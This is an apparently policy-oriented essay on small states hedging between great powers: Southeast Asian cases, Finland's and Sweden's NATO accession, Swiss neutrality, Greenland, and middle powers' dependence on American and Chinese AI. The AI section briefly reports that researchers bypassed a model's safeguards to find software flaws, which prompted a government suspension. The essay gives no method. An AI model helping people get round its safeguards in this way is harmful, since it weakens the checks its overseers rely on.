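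Over the same years Singapore built up its ties with China. The two countries have had a free trade agreement since 2009, and China has been Singapore's largest trading partner since 2013. Their forces also train together under a 2008 defence agreement, which they widened in 2019. But Singapore's military ties with the United States are much closer. It buys American fighter aircraft and sends about 1,000 military personnel to train in the United States, which helps explain why it is unclear whether Singapore passes a strict test of ambiguity.

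Both powers have reason to tolerate this. Singapore lies beside the Strait of Malacca, through which nearly 80 per cent of China's crude oil imports passed in 2016. If either power demanded that Singapore choose, it might drive the island and its port to the other side. In the earlier calculation, B is high for both powers. A small state that neither power badly needs has much less of this protection.

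China has still put pressure on Singapore. In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and Singapore expressed support for the ruling. That November the Hong Kong authorities seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan, where Singapore's army had trained since 1975 with China's tacit consent. Singapore got the vehicles back two months later, and cooperation with China recovered.

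### The Philippines changes course twice

Unlike Singapore, the Philippines has a territorial dispute with China. In 2012, after a two-month standoff, China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim. President Benigno Aquino brought the case that led to the tribunal's ruling, and in 2014 he agreed to let American forces rotate through Philippine bases again.

Rodrigo Duterte became president less than two weeks before the ruling and decided not to press it. Korolev quotes him as saying, "I will not go to war because we will not win it." He suspended joint patrols and major exercises with the United States in the South China Sea in exchange for better economic and diplomatic relations with China, but kept the 1951 defence treaty throughout his presidency. In 2020 he gave notice to end the agreement that lets American troops visit, then withdrew the notice the following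 year.

Duterte's policy calmed relations with China but did not settle the dispute, and China kept control of the shoal. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, turned back towards the United States and in 2023 gave its forces access to four more sites. Marcos could reverse the policy quickly because the treaty was still in force, and this may have been the policy's best feature. If Duterte had ended the treaty to please China, he would have given up his insurance, and the policy would no longer have been a hedge.

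### Southeast Asian opinion in 2026

Every year the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, asks people across Southeast Asia which power ASEAN should choose if it had to align with one. In the 2026 edition, *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin 2026), 52 per cent chose China and 48 per cent the United States. China also led in 2024, by one point (Malay Mail 2026), but the United States led in 2025, by 4.6 points.

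According to The Star's *Asean survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner* (2026), support for China was stronger in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore. Respondents in the Philippines, Vietnam and Myanmar preferred the United States. Singapore's government, which leans towards Washington on defence, therefore has to reckon with informed opinion at home that favours China.

The result is too close to show a shift towards Beijing, as Asialink's *When US leadership loses its sheen* also cautions. The Thaiger's *Southeast Asia leans toward China over US, 2026 survey finds* (2026) reports a sample of 2,008 people in 11 countries. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, and the institute surveys people in fields such as government, business and research, not the general public. Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast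 Asia*, a commentary from the institute's website, adds that more respondents worry about China's growing influence than welcome it.

Confidence in the United States had fallen, however. More than half the respondents named American leadership as their main geopolitical concern, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026). They answered in January and February, before the American and Israeli war with Iran began. Malay Mail reports that the region still preferred autonomy, which governments try to preserve by hedging to avoid the kind of choice the survey forced.

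### When hedging pays

The value of hedging depends on how likely a small state is to be forced to choose between the rival powers. Suppose aligning with one power has a value of 10 if that power proves a reliable patron and 0 if it does not. If the power has a probability r of being reliable, alignment is worth 10r on average.

Hedging pays 7, because neither power gives its best weapons or firmest promises to a state that might side with the other. If a crisis forces the state to choose, it joins late and on poor terms, and gets only 2. If the chance of a forced choice is q, hedging is worth 7(1 − q) + 2q, or 7 − 5q. Hedging is therefore the better policy when

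7 − 5q > 10r.

With r = 0.6, alignment is worth 6. Hedging is worth 6.5 if q = 0.1 but only 5.5 if q = 0.3, and the two policies are equal at q = 0.2. A fairly small rise in tension between the great powers can therefore make hedging the worse policy. If r is above 0.7, alignment is better even when nobody will ever force a choice.

Sharper rivalry between the United States and China has recently raised q in Asia, which favours choosing a side early, but doubts about American leadership have lowered r, which favours hedging. If r falls to 0.5 while q stays at 0.3, hedging is again the better choice, by 5.5 to 5.

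A government can also make a forced choice less harmful by training with a likely protector and preparing its ports to receive that protector's forces. Suppose this raises the value of a forced choice from 2 to 5. Hedging is then worth 7 − 2q, or 6.4 at q = 0.3, compared with 6 for an alliance. Singapore's carrier berth and the treaty that Duterte kept can both serve this purpose.

These averages don't show the worst outcomes. With r = 0.6, the aligned state has a 40 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, while the hedging state never gets less than 2. If "nothing" means the loss of independence, a cautious government may hedge even when alignment gives a better result on average. But the example treats r as fixed, and a patron may well be more reliable towards an ally that has stood by it for years, which would strengthen the case for alignment.

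### Whether hedgers fare better

Korolev comes closest to measuring whether hedging works. He counts it as successful if the state keeps its territory and its freedom to act. Of his five cases, Malaysia and Vietnam succeeded, the Philippines partly succeeded, and Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych failed.

He attributes the difference to three conditions. Hedging is easier where the great powers' rivalry is loose enough to leave small states some room. As the rivalry tightens, the hedger needs a protector who would actually help, and leaders who judge both the rivalry and the protector correctly. In his account, Georgia's leaders believed Russia's military was too backward to invade as it did in 2008, while leaders in Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines recognized their own weakness.

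Korolev acknowledges that five case studies are not a statistical test. The comparison also cannot show whether any of the five states would have done better by aligning, because he treats them all as hedgers. Many scholars would call Saakashvili's open pursuit of NATO membership balancing rather than hedging. Knowing the outcome also makes it hard to judge a leader's prudence fairly.

*Hedging under hegemony* (2025) built an index for 14 Latin American countries from their trade and arms purchases between 2013 and 2023. A score near 0.5 means that a country's ties with the United States and China are roughly balanced. Every country that hedged had a capable state, stable politics or a sound economy, and countries weak in both institutions and economic fundamentals aligned with one power. The study does not test whether hedging made countries safer or richer. Because the index combines trade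 and arms, a country can also score as balanced when it buys nearly all its arms from one power and does nearly all its trade with the other, even though it depends heavily on both.

A better test would compare hedgers with aligned states that faced similar dangers. Such pairs are hard to find, because the states in most danger are the least able to avoid choosing a side. Successful hedging is also hard to detect, because often nothing happens when it works.

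### How hedging fails

**Rivals demand exclusivity.** Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, wanted closer trade with both the European Union and Russia. The EU said Ukraine could not join Russia's customs union and also integrate further with Europe, and Russia pressed him to abandon a planned agreement with the EU. He suspended preparations to sign it in November 2013, mass protests followed, and he fled three months later. Russia then seized Crimea.

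Great powers can also pay or pressure smaller states to align only with them. In *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks*, Meyer and Wesseler (2025) used Cold War data to estimate how payments and economic threats changed other countries' alignment. Both worked but were expensive. The trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 applied similar pressure by allowing Washington to end the deal if Malaysia made a new trade agreement with a country that endangered essential American interests.

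**A hedging state can grow dependent on one power without noticing.** Suppose a country trades equally with two powers, and its trade with one grows by 10 per cent a year and with the other by 3 per cent. After ten years the faster-growing partner accounts for 66 per cent of the combined trade, even if the government never decided to favour it. Debt can build up in the same way. Laos borrowed from China to build dams and a railway, and now owes China about half of its external public debt.

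Hedging can make both powers distrust a small state. Haacke and Ciorciari point out that others may read mixed signals as disloyalty or indecision. Secrecy adds to the danger. According to the Asan Forum, Malaysia publicly denied that American P-8 aircraft could fly from its territory, while American sources said they could. Such a denial avoids a quarrel with China for a while, but if it proves false, both powers have reason to doubt the government's next assurance.

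| Failure | Signs | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals demand exclusivity | Agreements contain clauses about third countries; a power sets deadlines or treats civilian projects as military ones | Refuse such clauses to both sides; bargain together with other small states; prepare a fallback |
| Dependence grows on one side | One partner's share of trade, debt or spare parts rises every year; officials consult it on matters that do not concern it | Review the shares yearly and set ceilings; bring in other partners, such as Japan |
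| Both powers lose trust | Each asks for proof of loyalty; visits, intelligence and arms deliveries slow down on both sides | Tell both the same thing; promise little and keep to it; justify refusals by a rule announced earlier |

When ASEAN's members act together, a great power that demands they choose a side risks alienating ten countries instead of one. China evidently saw this, since it objected to members consulting one another before they negotiated with it over the South China Sea. But ASEAN decides by consensus, and its members disagree about China. Because of that disagreement, their defence ministers ended a 2015 meeting without a joint statement.

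A small state can declare a principle in advance without anyone else's consent. Vietnam's defence policy rules out military alliances, foreign bases, siding with one country against another, and the use or threat of force. When Vietnam refuses an American request for a base, it can point to a rule that applies equally to China. But the rule also makes it harder for Vietnam to call for help.

Singapore has also stood by its principles when doing so hurt its interests. It supported the 2016 South China Sea ruling despite China's anger, and in 2022 it imposed sanctions on Russia, arguing that small states cannot accept one country invading another. Both powers are more likely to believe that a government holds a principle if it has acted on that principle to its own disadvantage.

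## Deciding whether to give up neutrality after 2022

Finland and Sweden stayed out of military alliances for three decades after the Cold War, though they trained with NATO and could fight alongside its forces. Both applied to join NATO within three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Switzerland, Austria, Ireland and Moldova stayed neutral. Membership gave Finland and Sweden a stronger deterrent against Russia but made them more dependent on the United States, which in 2026 pressed Denmark, an ally, for control of Greenland.

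### The option Finland kept open

After 1991 Finnish governments described their policy as military non-alignment with a credible national defence. From 2004 they also stated in policy reports that Finland could apply to NATO if it wished. This gave Russia a reason for restraint, because frightening the Finns could push them into the alliance. Finland also made sure that it could join quickly. It entered NATO's Partnership for Peace, a programme for non-members, in 1994, and in 2021 it chose 64 American F-35 fighters for its air force.

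In December 2021 Russia published draft treaties under which NATO would admit no new members. *From Finlandisation and post-Finlandisation to the end of Finlandisation* quotes President Sauli Niinistö as saying that Finland and Sweden had been non-aligned by choice, and that Russia was now denying that they had a choice. The invasion two months later showed that Russia was willing to attack a neighbour. Niinistö's answer to Putin was "Look in the mirror" when a journalist asked how Putin would react to a Finnish application.

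Until the invasion, most Finns did not want to use the option of joining NATO. The think tank EVA, which has polled them on membership every year since 1998, found 26 per cent in favour in autumn 2021 (*There has been a sharp increase in support for NATO membership*, 2021) and 60 per cent the following March (*Russia’s invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns*, 2022). By May, a poll for the public broadcaster, Yle, put support at 76 per cent (Bloomberg, *Finnish Support for NATO Membership Jumps to 76% in Latest Poll*, 2022). In Sweden, Jansson and Lundin's *Opinion on NATO* (2024) describes the largest year-to-year change in opinion that the SOM Institute, a Swedish survey centre, has measured on any question.

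| Survey | Date | For membership | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, EVA | Autumn 2021 | 26% | 40% |
| Finland, EVA | March 2022 | 60% | 19% |
| Finland, Yle | February 2022, after the invasion | 53% | 28% |
| Finland, Yle | May 2022 | 76% | 12% |
| Sweden, SOM Institute | Autumn 2021 | 29% | 29% |
| Sweden, SOM Institute | Autumn 2022 | 64% | 14% |

Finnish voters shifted towards NATO membership before their government did. In March 2022, 48 per cent told the think tank EVA that they would support membership even if the country's leaders opposed it. Sweden's prime minister, Magdalena Andersson, said that month that an application would destabilize the region, and her party changed its position only in mid-May.

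The Finnish parliament voted for NATO membership by 188 to 8, and Finland and Sweden both applied on 18 May. Some Finnish opponents wanted a referendum and thought the process was rushed. One argued that after Ukraine, Russia would not invade anyone else soon. She may have been right, but that was also a reason to apply at once, while much of the Russian army was fighting in Ukraine.

### Why Finland wanted full membership

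*The Foreign Affairs Committee report* (2022), from the Finnish Parliament, compared the alternatives to joining NATO. An alliance with Sweden alone would have deterred Russia less. The European Union's treaties already obliged its members to help one another if attacked, but each could decide what help to give. The EU also had no joint command or plans for defending its members, and 21 of them relied on NATO. Finland had defence agreements with the United States and Britain, but these created no legal duty to fight, and both countries would commit their forces to NATO first in a crisis.

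Article 5 of NATO's treaty requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary" when another is attacked. But NATO also has a joint command, defence plans and regular exercises. Belgium had promises of help in 1940 without these arrangements. The committee put the direct cost of membership at €60–100 million a year, or 1 to 1.5 per cent of Finland's defence budget.

### The wait between application and membership

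A state that applies to join an alliance may be in more danger until it is admitted, because it has angered its neighbour and does not yet have the alliance's protection. If the neighbour expects membership to make an attack much harder, it may prefer to attack before the state joins.

Suppose a country that stays out of an alliance faces a 1 per cent risk of attack each year. If it applies to join, the risk is 3 per cent a year until it becomes a member and 0.3 per cent a year afterwards. Over twenty years, the total risk of attack is 18.2 per cent if it stays out. If it applies, the total is 8.4 per cent with a one-year wait but 17.9 per cent with a five-year wait, so a long delay can cancel almost all the benefit of joining.

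Finland and Sweden sought promises of support for this period. On 11 May 2022, a week before they applied, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, signed declarations with both countries on mutual help if either side were attacked. The United States and the Nordic members of NATO also promised support. None of these promises had the force of a treaty. Finland's army, which could mobilize 280,000 troops, and Russia's losses in Ukraine probably did more to keep the country safe. Russia cut off electricity and gas exports to Finland that May, but Finland found other supplies.

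All NATO members had to approve each application. By October 2022 only Turkey and Hungary had not ratified those of Finland and Sweden. Turkey accused both applicants, especially Sweden, of sheltering members of Kurdish groups that it considers terrorist. Hungary complained about Swedish criticism of its democracy. Finland joined on 4 April 2023, almost eleven months after applying, and Sweden on 7 March 2024, almost twenty-two months after applying.

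Sweden made concessions while it waited, tightening its terrorism laws and resuming arms exports to Turkey. The Hungarian parliament approved Sweden's membership three days after Sweden agreed to sell Hungary four fighter aircraft. The United States approved a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey as soon as Turkey had ratified Sweden's membership. A small state that applies to an alliance in an emergency has to bargain with its future allies as well as face its neighbour, and any of those allies can delay its entry over an unrelated grievance.

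### Finland's border and defence since accession

In the second half of 2023, about 1,300 people without visas crossed from Russia into Finland to seek asylum. Finland accused Moscow of sending them, which Moscow denied. Finland has kept all its land crossings with Russia closed since 15 December 2023. In July 2024 parliament passed the Border Security Act, which lets the government restrict asylum applications in parts of the border area if other measures fail. Legal experts objected that the act breached Finland's human rights obligations. The act therefore needed a five-sixths majority, as the law extending Kekkonen's term had in 1973.

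Xinhua's *Finland to extend border security law, keep land crossings with Russia closed* (2026) reports that parliament voted on 18 November to extend the border security act to the end of 2028. The interior ministry said closing the crossings had been enough to stop the arrivals so far. According to The Northern Voices, a small news site, the closure has been costly for Lappeenranta and Imatra, whose shops and hotels depended on Russian visitors.

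Russia had done something similar in the autumn of 2015, when it suddenly let people without proper visas cross into Finland, which was then non-aligned, and into Norway, which was in NATO. The later pressure was therefore not necessarily a result of joining NATO.

Finland has also changed its defence policy. An agreement signed in December 2023 gives American forces access to 15 Finnish military areas. In January 2026 Finland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and it plans to spend at least 3 per cent of GDP on defence by 2029. Russia re-established its Leningrad Military District in 2024 and has been expanding its bases near the border.

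### The states that stayed neutral

A Russian army marching on Switzerland, Austria or Ireland would have to cross NATO countries first, so the alliance protects all three to some extent even though they haven't joined. Moldova lacks this protection, and about 1,500 Russian soldiers are already stationed in its breakaway region of Transnistria.

| State | Basis of its neutrality | Decisions since 2022 |
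|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Permanent neutrality, recognized in 1815 | Adopted most EU sanctions; refused to let other states pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine; rejected a stricter definition in 2026 |
| Austria | Constitutional law of 1955 | Applied EU sanctions; joined Sky Shield, a European project to buy air defences together; plans to spend 2% of GDP on defence by 2032 |
| Ireland | Government policy of staying out of alliances | Gave Ukraine non-lethal aid; in 2025 the government drafted a law to let it send larger missions abroad without UN approval |
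| Moldova | Constitution of 1994, which also bans foreign troops | Became an EU candidate in 2022; in 2024 just over half of voters backed making EU membership a constitutional goal |

Moldova shows that a neutrality clause does little for a state that can't enforce it. Russian troops have remained in Transnistria for more than thirty years despite the constitution's ban on foreign troops. Moldova's leaders have looked for safety in the EU rather than NATO, partly because most Moldovans oppose joining the alliance.

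Switzerland had the most direct debate about what neutrality requires. Its government hesitated for a few days in February 2022, then adopted the EU's sanctions. Opponents, many of them close to the right-wing Swiss People's Party, collected signatures for a constitutional amendment. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* (2026), the amendment would have banned sanctions against countries at war unless the UN imposed them, and cooperation with any military alliance unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be attacked.

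On 27 September 2026, 70.1 per cent of Swiss voters rejected the neutrality amendment. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* concludes that the Swiss accept neutrality as a tool the government can adapt to circumstances, and that many doubted the motives of the amendment's supporters.

The amendment had practical weaknesses too. It would have let Switzerland join only UN sanctions, and Russia and the other four permanent members of the Security Council can veto any against themselves. Its rule on alliances would have repeated Belgium's mistake of 1939–40 by putting off joint planning until an attack was imminent. Supporters could answer that Switzerland is far safer than Belgium was, and that a strict rule is easier for other countries to trust. But following the law of neutrality would not have been enough to keep that trust, since Russia objected to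 sanctions that the law allows.

### Whether past wars or present threats decide

The political scientist Dan Reiter tested two explanations of why some small powers join alliances and others stay neutral. One is balance-of-threat theory, which predicts that states seek allies when they are in danger. The other is that states learn from great wars, repeating what worked and avoiding what failed.

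In *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, Reiter (1994) examined small powers' peacetime choices after each of the two world wars. He counted neutrality as a failure if the country had been invaded. For countries that had been allied, he used population to compare their losses in the war with their gains in the peace. He then recorded whether each country wanted an alliance with a great power, even if no great power was willing. Because a country's policy usually changes little from year to year, he sampled years at intervals instead of using them all.

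A country's own experience in the last world war predicted its choice between neutrality and alliance very well, and threat added little. When Reiter added four measures of military threat to the model, its fit improved only slightly (a test statistic of 5.39), and chance alone would produce an improvement that large about one time in four. All seven measures other than wartime experience did improve the fit when tested together (a statistic of 14.8, significant at the 5 per cent level). Threat therefore had some effect, but it was small and may even have made alliances less likely.

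Reiter (1996) extended the study with detailed cases in *Crucible of Beliefs*. Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway were neutral when Germany invaded them in 1940, and all three joined NATO in 1949. Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland, which had escaped invasion, did not join. Geography cannot easily explain this difference, because Sweden was closer to the Soviet Union than Belgium or the Netherlands. Reiter acknowledges that the theory fails for Belgium in 1936, when the country gave up its alliance with France mainly for domestic reasons.

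The decisions of 2022 only partly fit this finding. Switzerland and Ireland behaved as it predicts, but they were also in little danger, which explains their choices equally well. Finland seems to fit, since the Soviet Union attacked it in 1939, when it was neutral and had no allies. Several members of parliament quoted a veteran general's lesson from that war, "never again alone", in the debate on membership. The Winter War may explain why the invasion of Ukraine frightened Finns so much, but not why they changed their minds in 2022. They already knew its lesson in June 1996, when they were free to join an alliance and 70 per cent of them opposed NATO membership.

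Sweden is the more useful test, because its history favored neutrality while the present threat favored alliance. It had been at peace since 1814 and had stayed out of both world wars, so under Reiter's theory it should have remained non-aligned. Instead, it applied to NATO within three months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a country it does not border. Finland's decision also mattered, because it would have left Sweden as the only Nordic country outside the alliance. Reiter's theory concerns world wars, and he found that a country's own experience mattered most, so it is hard to defend the theory by counting the invasion of Ukraine as a formative event for Sweden. Two countries cannot overturn a statistical result, but the Swedish case suggests that a sudden and visible threat can outweigh two centuries of successful neutrality.

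### The case against leaving neutrality

**Joining an alliance may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent.** Finland's accession doubled NATO's land border with Russia and brought the alliance closer to St Petersburg and to the Kola Peninsula, where Russia bases many of its nuclear submarines. Suppose the calculation for a neutral state has p = 0.8, V = 60, C = 35 and B = 15. War is worth 0.8 × 60 − 35 = 13 to its neighbour, slightly less than B, so neutrality is just enough to prevent an attack.

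Suppose that joining an alliance raises V to 70, because the neighbour wants to remove the new threat, and lowers B to 5. If the allies stay away, war is worth 0.8 × 70 − 35 = 21 to the neighbour, which is more than B, so it attacks. If they fight, p falls to 0.3 and C rises to 60, so war is worth −39. If the chance of allied help is r, war is worth 21 − 60r. The alliance therefore deters an attack only if the neighbour believes r is above about 27 per cent. Below that figure, the state would have been safer staying neutral.

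The provocation argument therefore assumes that neutrality was still working. If the neighbour's gain from peace had already fallen from 15 to 10, it would attack the neutral state anyway. Finns and Swedes had good reason in 2022 to fear that something like this had happened. Putin said that June that he had no problem with the two countries joining, but that he would respond if NATO moved troops and equipment there. Norway reduced friction over such deployments during the Cold War by refusing to host foreign bases or nuclear weapons in peacetime. Finland's parliamentary committee considered this model but saw no need for conditions in the application, partly because they could later weaken the country's protection.

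**A state that gives up neutrality may lose its role as a mediator.** Cold War Finland hosted arms control talks and the 1975 conference on European security. But staying neutral does not guarantee that role. In August 2022 Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that Swiss sanctions had ended the country's neutrality. Turkey, a NATO member that imposed no sanctions, had hosted peace talks between Russia and Ukraine in Istanbul that spring. Warring states seem to care more about a mediator's recent conduct than about its legal status.

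**As a NATO member, Finland depends on the United States.** The Finnish committee acknowledged that NATO's deterrent ultimately relies on American forces and nuclear weapons. Finland's new fighters also need American spare parts and software. Critics in the Finnish parliament warned in 2022 against following a superpower's lead, and the dispute over Greenland later gave their warning more weight.

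### When the protector becomes the threat: Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, and a 1951 defence agreement lets the United States keep bases there. In January 2026, while President Trump was threatening to annex the island, several European allies sent small groups of soldiers to support Denmark. He announced tariffs on eight of these countries, including Sweden, which had been in NATO for less than two years, and Finland. He withdrew the threat a few days later.

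In September Trump announced a deal that he said gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland", according to CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S* (2026). But the Danish and Greenlandic governments insisted that Greenland remained under their sovereignty, according to The Irish Times' *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory’s sovereignty* (2026).

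The agreement amends the 1951 agreement. It strengthens the American military presence and lets Washington block some foreign investments, according to Euronews' *No, Greenland isn't being handed over to Trump* (2026). Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November. Denmark's parliament ratified it unanimously on 19 November, hoping to end the standoff, according to *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict* (Jacobsen and Little, 2026).

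Denmark accommodated its ally, the United States, by giving up part of its control over what happens in Greenland while keeping the territory. The military terms added relatively little to what the United States could already do under the 1951 agreement. The power to block investments is a more serious concession, because it reaches beyond defence into Greenland's economy. The two sides' conflicting descriptions of the deal are also a risk, because a later American president could cite Trump's version to ask for more.

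NATO could not have defended Denmark against the United States. The alliance acts by consensus, so Washington could have blocked any decision, and the other members' forces were much weaker than American forces. Lord Houghton had raised the same objection to the Luxembourg guarantee in 1867.

Denmark would not necessarily have been safer as a neutral. The United States wanted Greenland for its location, which neutrality would not have changed, and Britain occupied neutral Iceland in 1940. As a NATO member, Denmark at least had allies willing to send soldiers and face tariffs alongside it. An American attack would also have destroyed an alliance that many in Washington still valued. Membership therefore raised B in the calculation for the United States.

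For Finland and Sweden, the more immediate danger is that Moscow will expect less American help. In the example above, deterrence holds if r falls from 90 to 50 per cent, but not if it falls to 20. The two countries can raise the lower figure by planning with Britain, Poland and their Nordic and Baltic neighbours for a war in which American forces arrive late or not at all. They can also stock the ammunition and spare parts they would otherwise need from the United States in the first months.

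### Signs that the choice needs another look

For a neutral state:

- A powerful neighbour claims the right to decide which alliances the state may join.
- The neighbour attacks another country that has no allies.
- Foreign troops stay on the state's territory after its government has asked them to leave.
- The alliance begins to close its door, or one of its members becomes likely to veto new applicants.

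For a state that has joined:

- Its protector claims an ally's territory, or uses tariffs to punish members that support one another.
- The protector asks for powers that have little to do with defence, such as a veto over investment.
- The allies' plans have no version in which the protector stays at home.

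## States that depend on a dominant AI power

Many countries now depend on foreign AI much as Finland's fighter aircraft depend on American software and spare parts. The leading American models run on servers that their developers control, and users abroad reach them over the internet. A government with authority over a developer can therefore cut off foreign users without using military force. For a dependent state, this looks like a more immediate danger than invasion, and it resembles Malaysia's threat to turn off Singapore's water.

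Many governments have responded with "sovereign AI" strategies. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper from the British institute Chatham House, uses the term to mean a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. The paper concludes that no strategy guarantees full sovereignty.

### The size of the gap

The sums below come from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from an American think tank.

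| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| American private investment in AI, 2025 | About $286 billion |
| Chinese private investment in AI, 2025, excluding much state funding | $12.4 billion |
| Capital spending by five American technology companies, 2026, much of it for AI | More than $700 billion |
| Public and private money the EU seeks for up to seven large AI computing centres | €30 billion (about $35 billion) |

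The European sum would cover several years, yet it is only about 5 per cent of what the five companies may spend in one.

Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, cites an estimate that the United States and China control 90 per cent of the world's computing power. She writes that 90 per cent of India's AI computing runs on American servers, and that all of the more than 38,000 AI processors in India's national programme are foreign. A country that owns its models can still depend on foreign hardware. South Korea has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI, but its national models run on chips from the American company Nvidia.

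Suppliers of other technology have already used this kind of power. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. In 2026 the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of the war with Iran at the White House's request. Gupta also warns that an AI supplier could slow its service or quietly substitute an older model, which a customer would find much harder to prove.

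### The suspension of June 2026

The American developer Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defence against cyberattacks. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the order covered the company's foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

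According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process.

American users got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos access for its foreign partners.

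The interruption was short and Anthropic's other models kept working, so it probably did little lasting damage abroad. But the order took effect immediately and made no exception for allies. Anthropic has since promised the government early access to test its most advanced models. That may prevent another sudden suspension, but it also gives Washington an earlier chance to influence what foreigners can use.

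### Pax Silica and China's rival organization

In 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding agreement to secure supplies of AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. It has about two dozen members, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and India. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and Washington presses them to coordinate their export controls. The European Union joined in late June 2026, although France at first objected. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that the White House was then restricting Europeans' access to the most advanced models.

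In July the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. He promoted China's open-weight models, which users can download and run without the maker's continuing permission. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, joined both groups.

Washington then considered making countries choose sides. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a looser American statement on AI. The draft called Pax Silica "a commitment" that a country could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Lazarus (2026), in *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race*, summed up the threat as exclusion for countries that hedge. Reuters could not determine when the United States would send the letter, or whether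 officials would change it first.

The draft never names China, and Brookings observes that its wording is broad enough to cover joint projects among middle powers even when China is not involved. For Japan or Germany, that breadth could matter more than the choice between the two superpowers.

*The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the China analyst Rui Ma's argument that the letter might do Washington more harm than good, because China was promoting open technology while the United States used access as a weapon. But the article also cites a Reuters report from July that Beijing was weighing restrictions on overseas access to its leading models. Countries can keep the Chinese models they have already downloaded, but they cannot be sure of getting later ones.

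### Four courses for middle powers

Chatham House sets out four courses: specialize, align, share and hedge.

A country that specializes makes something others cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract chipmaker. In the earlier calculation, such a company raises B, which is what a stronger power gains by leaving the country alone. Specializing requires heavy investment in a component that may not stay important. A country can also lose its advantage when a foreign company buys the firm that provides it. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for Britain.

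A supplier that uses its leverage over a dependent state can lose it. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers.

The United Arab Emirates chose to align with the United States. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of very large data centres, and used its money, energy and location to bargain for access to advanced models. Alignment is quick and spares a country the cost of developing its own technology. An Emirati official argued in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that the United States needs its technology to be used worldwide to maintain its position.

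An aligned country gives up the rival's technology and depends on its patron's policy staying the same. Bremmer (2026), in *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?*, doubts that governments should bet on President Trump's policies, which may not last. The June order applied even to citizens of the closest partners. Hosting a patron's equipment can also draw attacks from the patron's enemies, as hosting a foreign base can. During the 2026 war, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates.

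Chatham House advises aligned states to get the terms in writing, including when the patron may suspend access. A written agreement might secure notice or compensation, but it would probably not stop an order issued on national security grounds. *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that middle powers should compete to adopt AI well rather than to build it, and lists durable access among the problems they must solve. If access is not durable, rapid adoption makes a cut-off more harmful.

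The European Union is the main example of sharing. Its members jointly fund supercomputers and research and have a common AI law, which makes it harder for a superpower to isolate one of them. The drawback is that they must agree. Gaia-X, a project for a European cloud, spent years on standards and pilot schemes without producing a competitor to the American companies. Brookings contrasts it with the aircraft maker Airbus, which had its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery and customers with binding orders.

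Japan hedges by combining American chips and cloud services with domestic partners and Japanese-language models for government. Hedging takes expertise, and a country can slip into dependence on one supplier as its data and staff skills become tied to that supplier's products. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align with a superpower on selected issues and try to act as go-betweens on AI rules. These strategies require some tolerance from both superpowers. The draft letter would make hedging less attractive by raising q, the chance of a forced choice in the earlier hedging example.

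### Pooling some layers and keeping a fallback

Brookings proposes that middle powers combine parts of these strategies. They would pool what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each country would control its own applications. They would remain in Pax Silica where their interests matched Washington's.

The proposal focuses on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and ports. American companies are less entrenched in these areas than in general-purpose AI, and buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. China is already strong in this field and had 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings advises against competing with it on cost.

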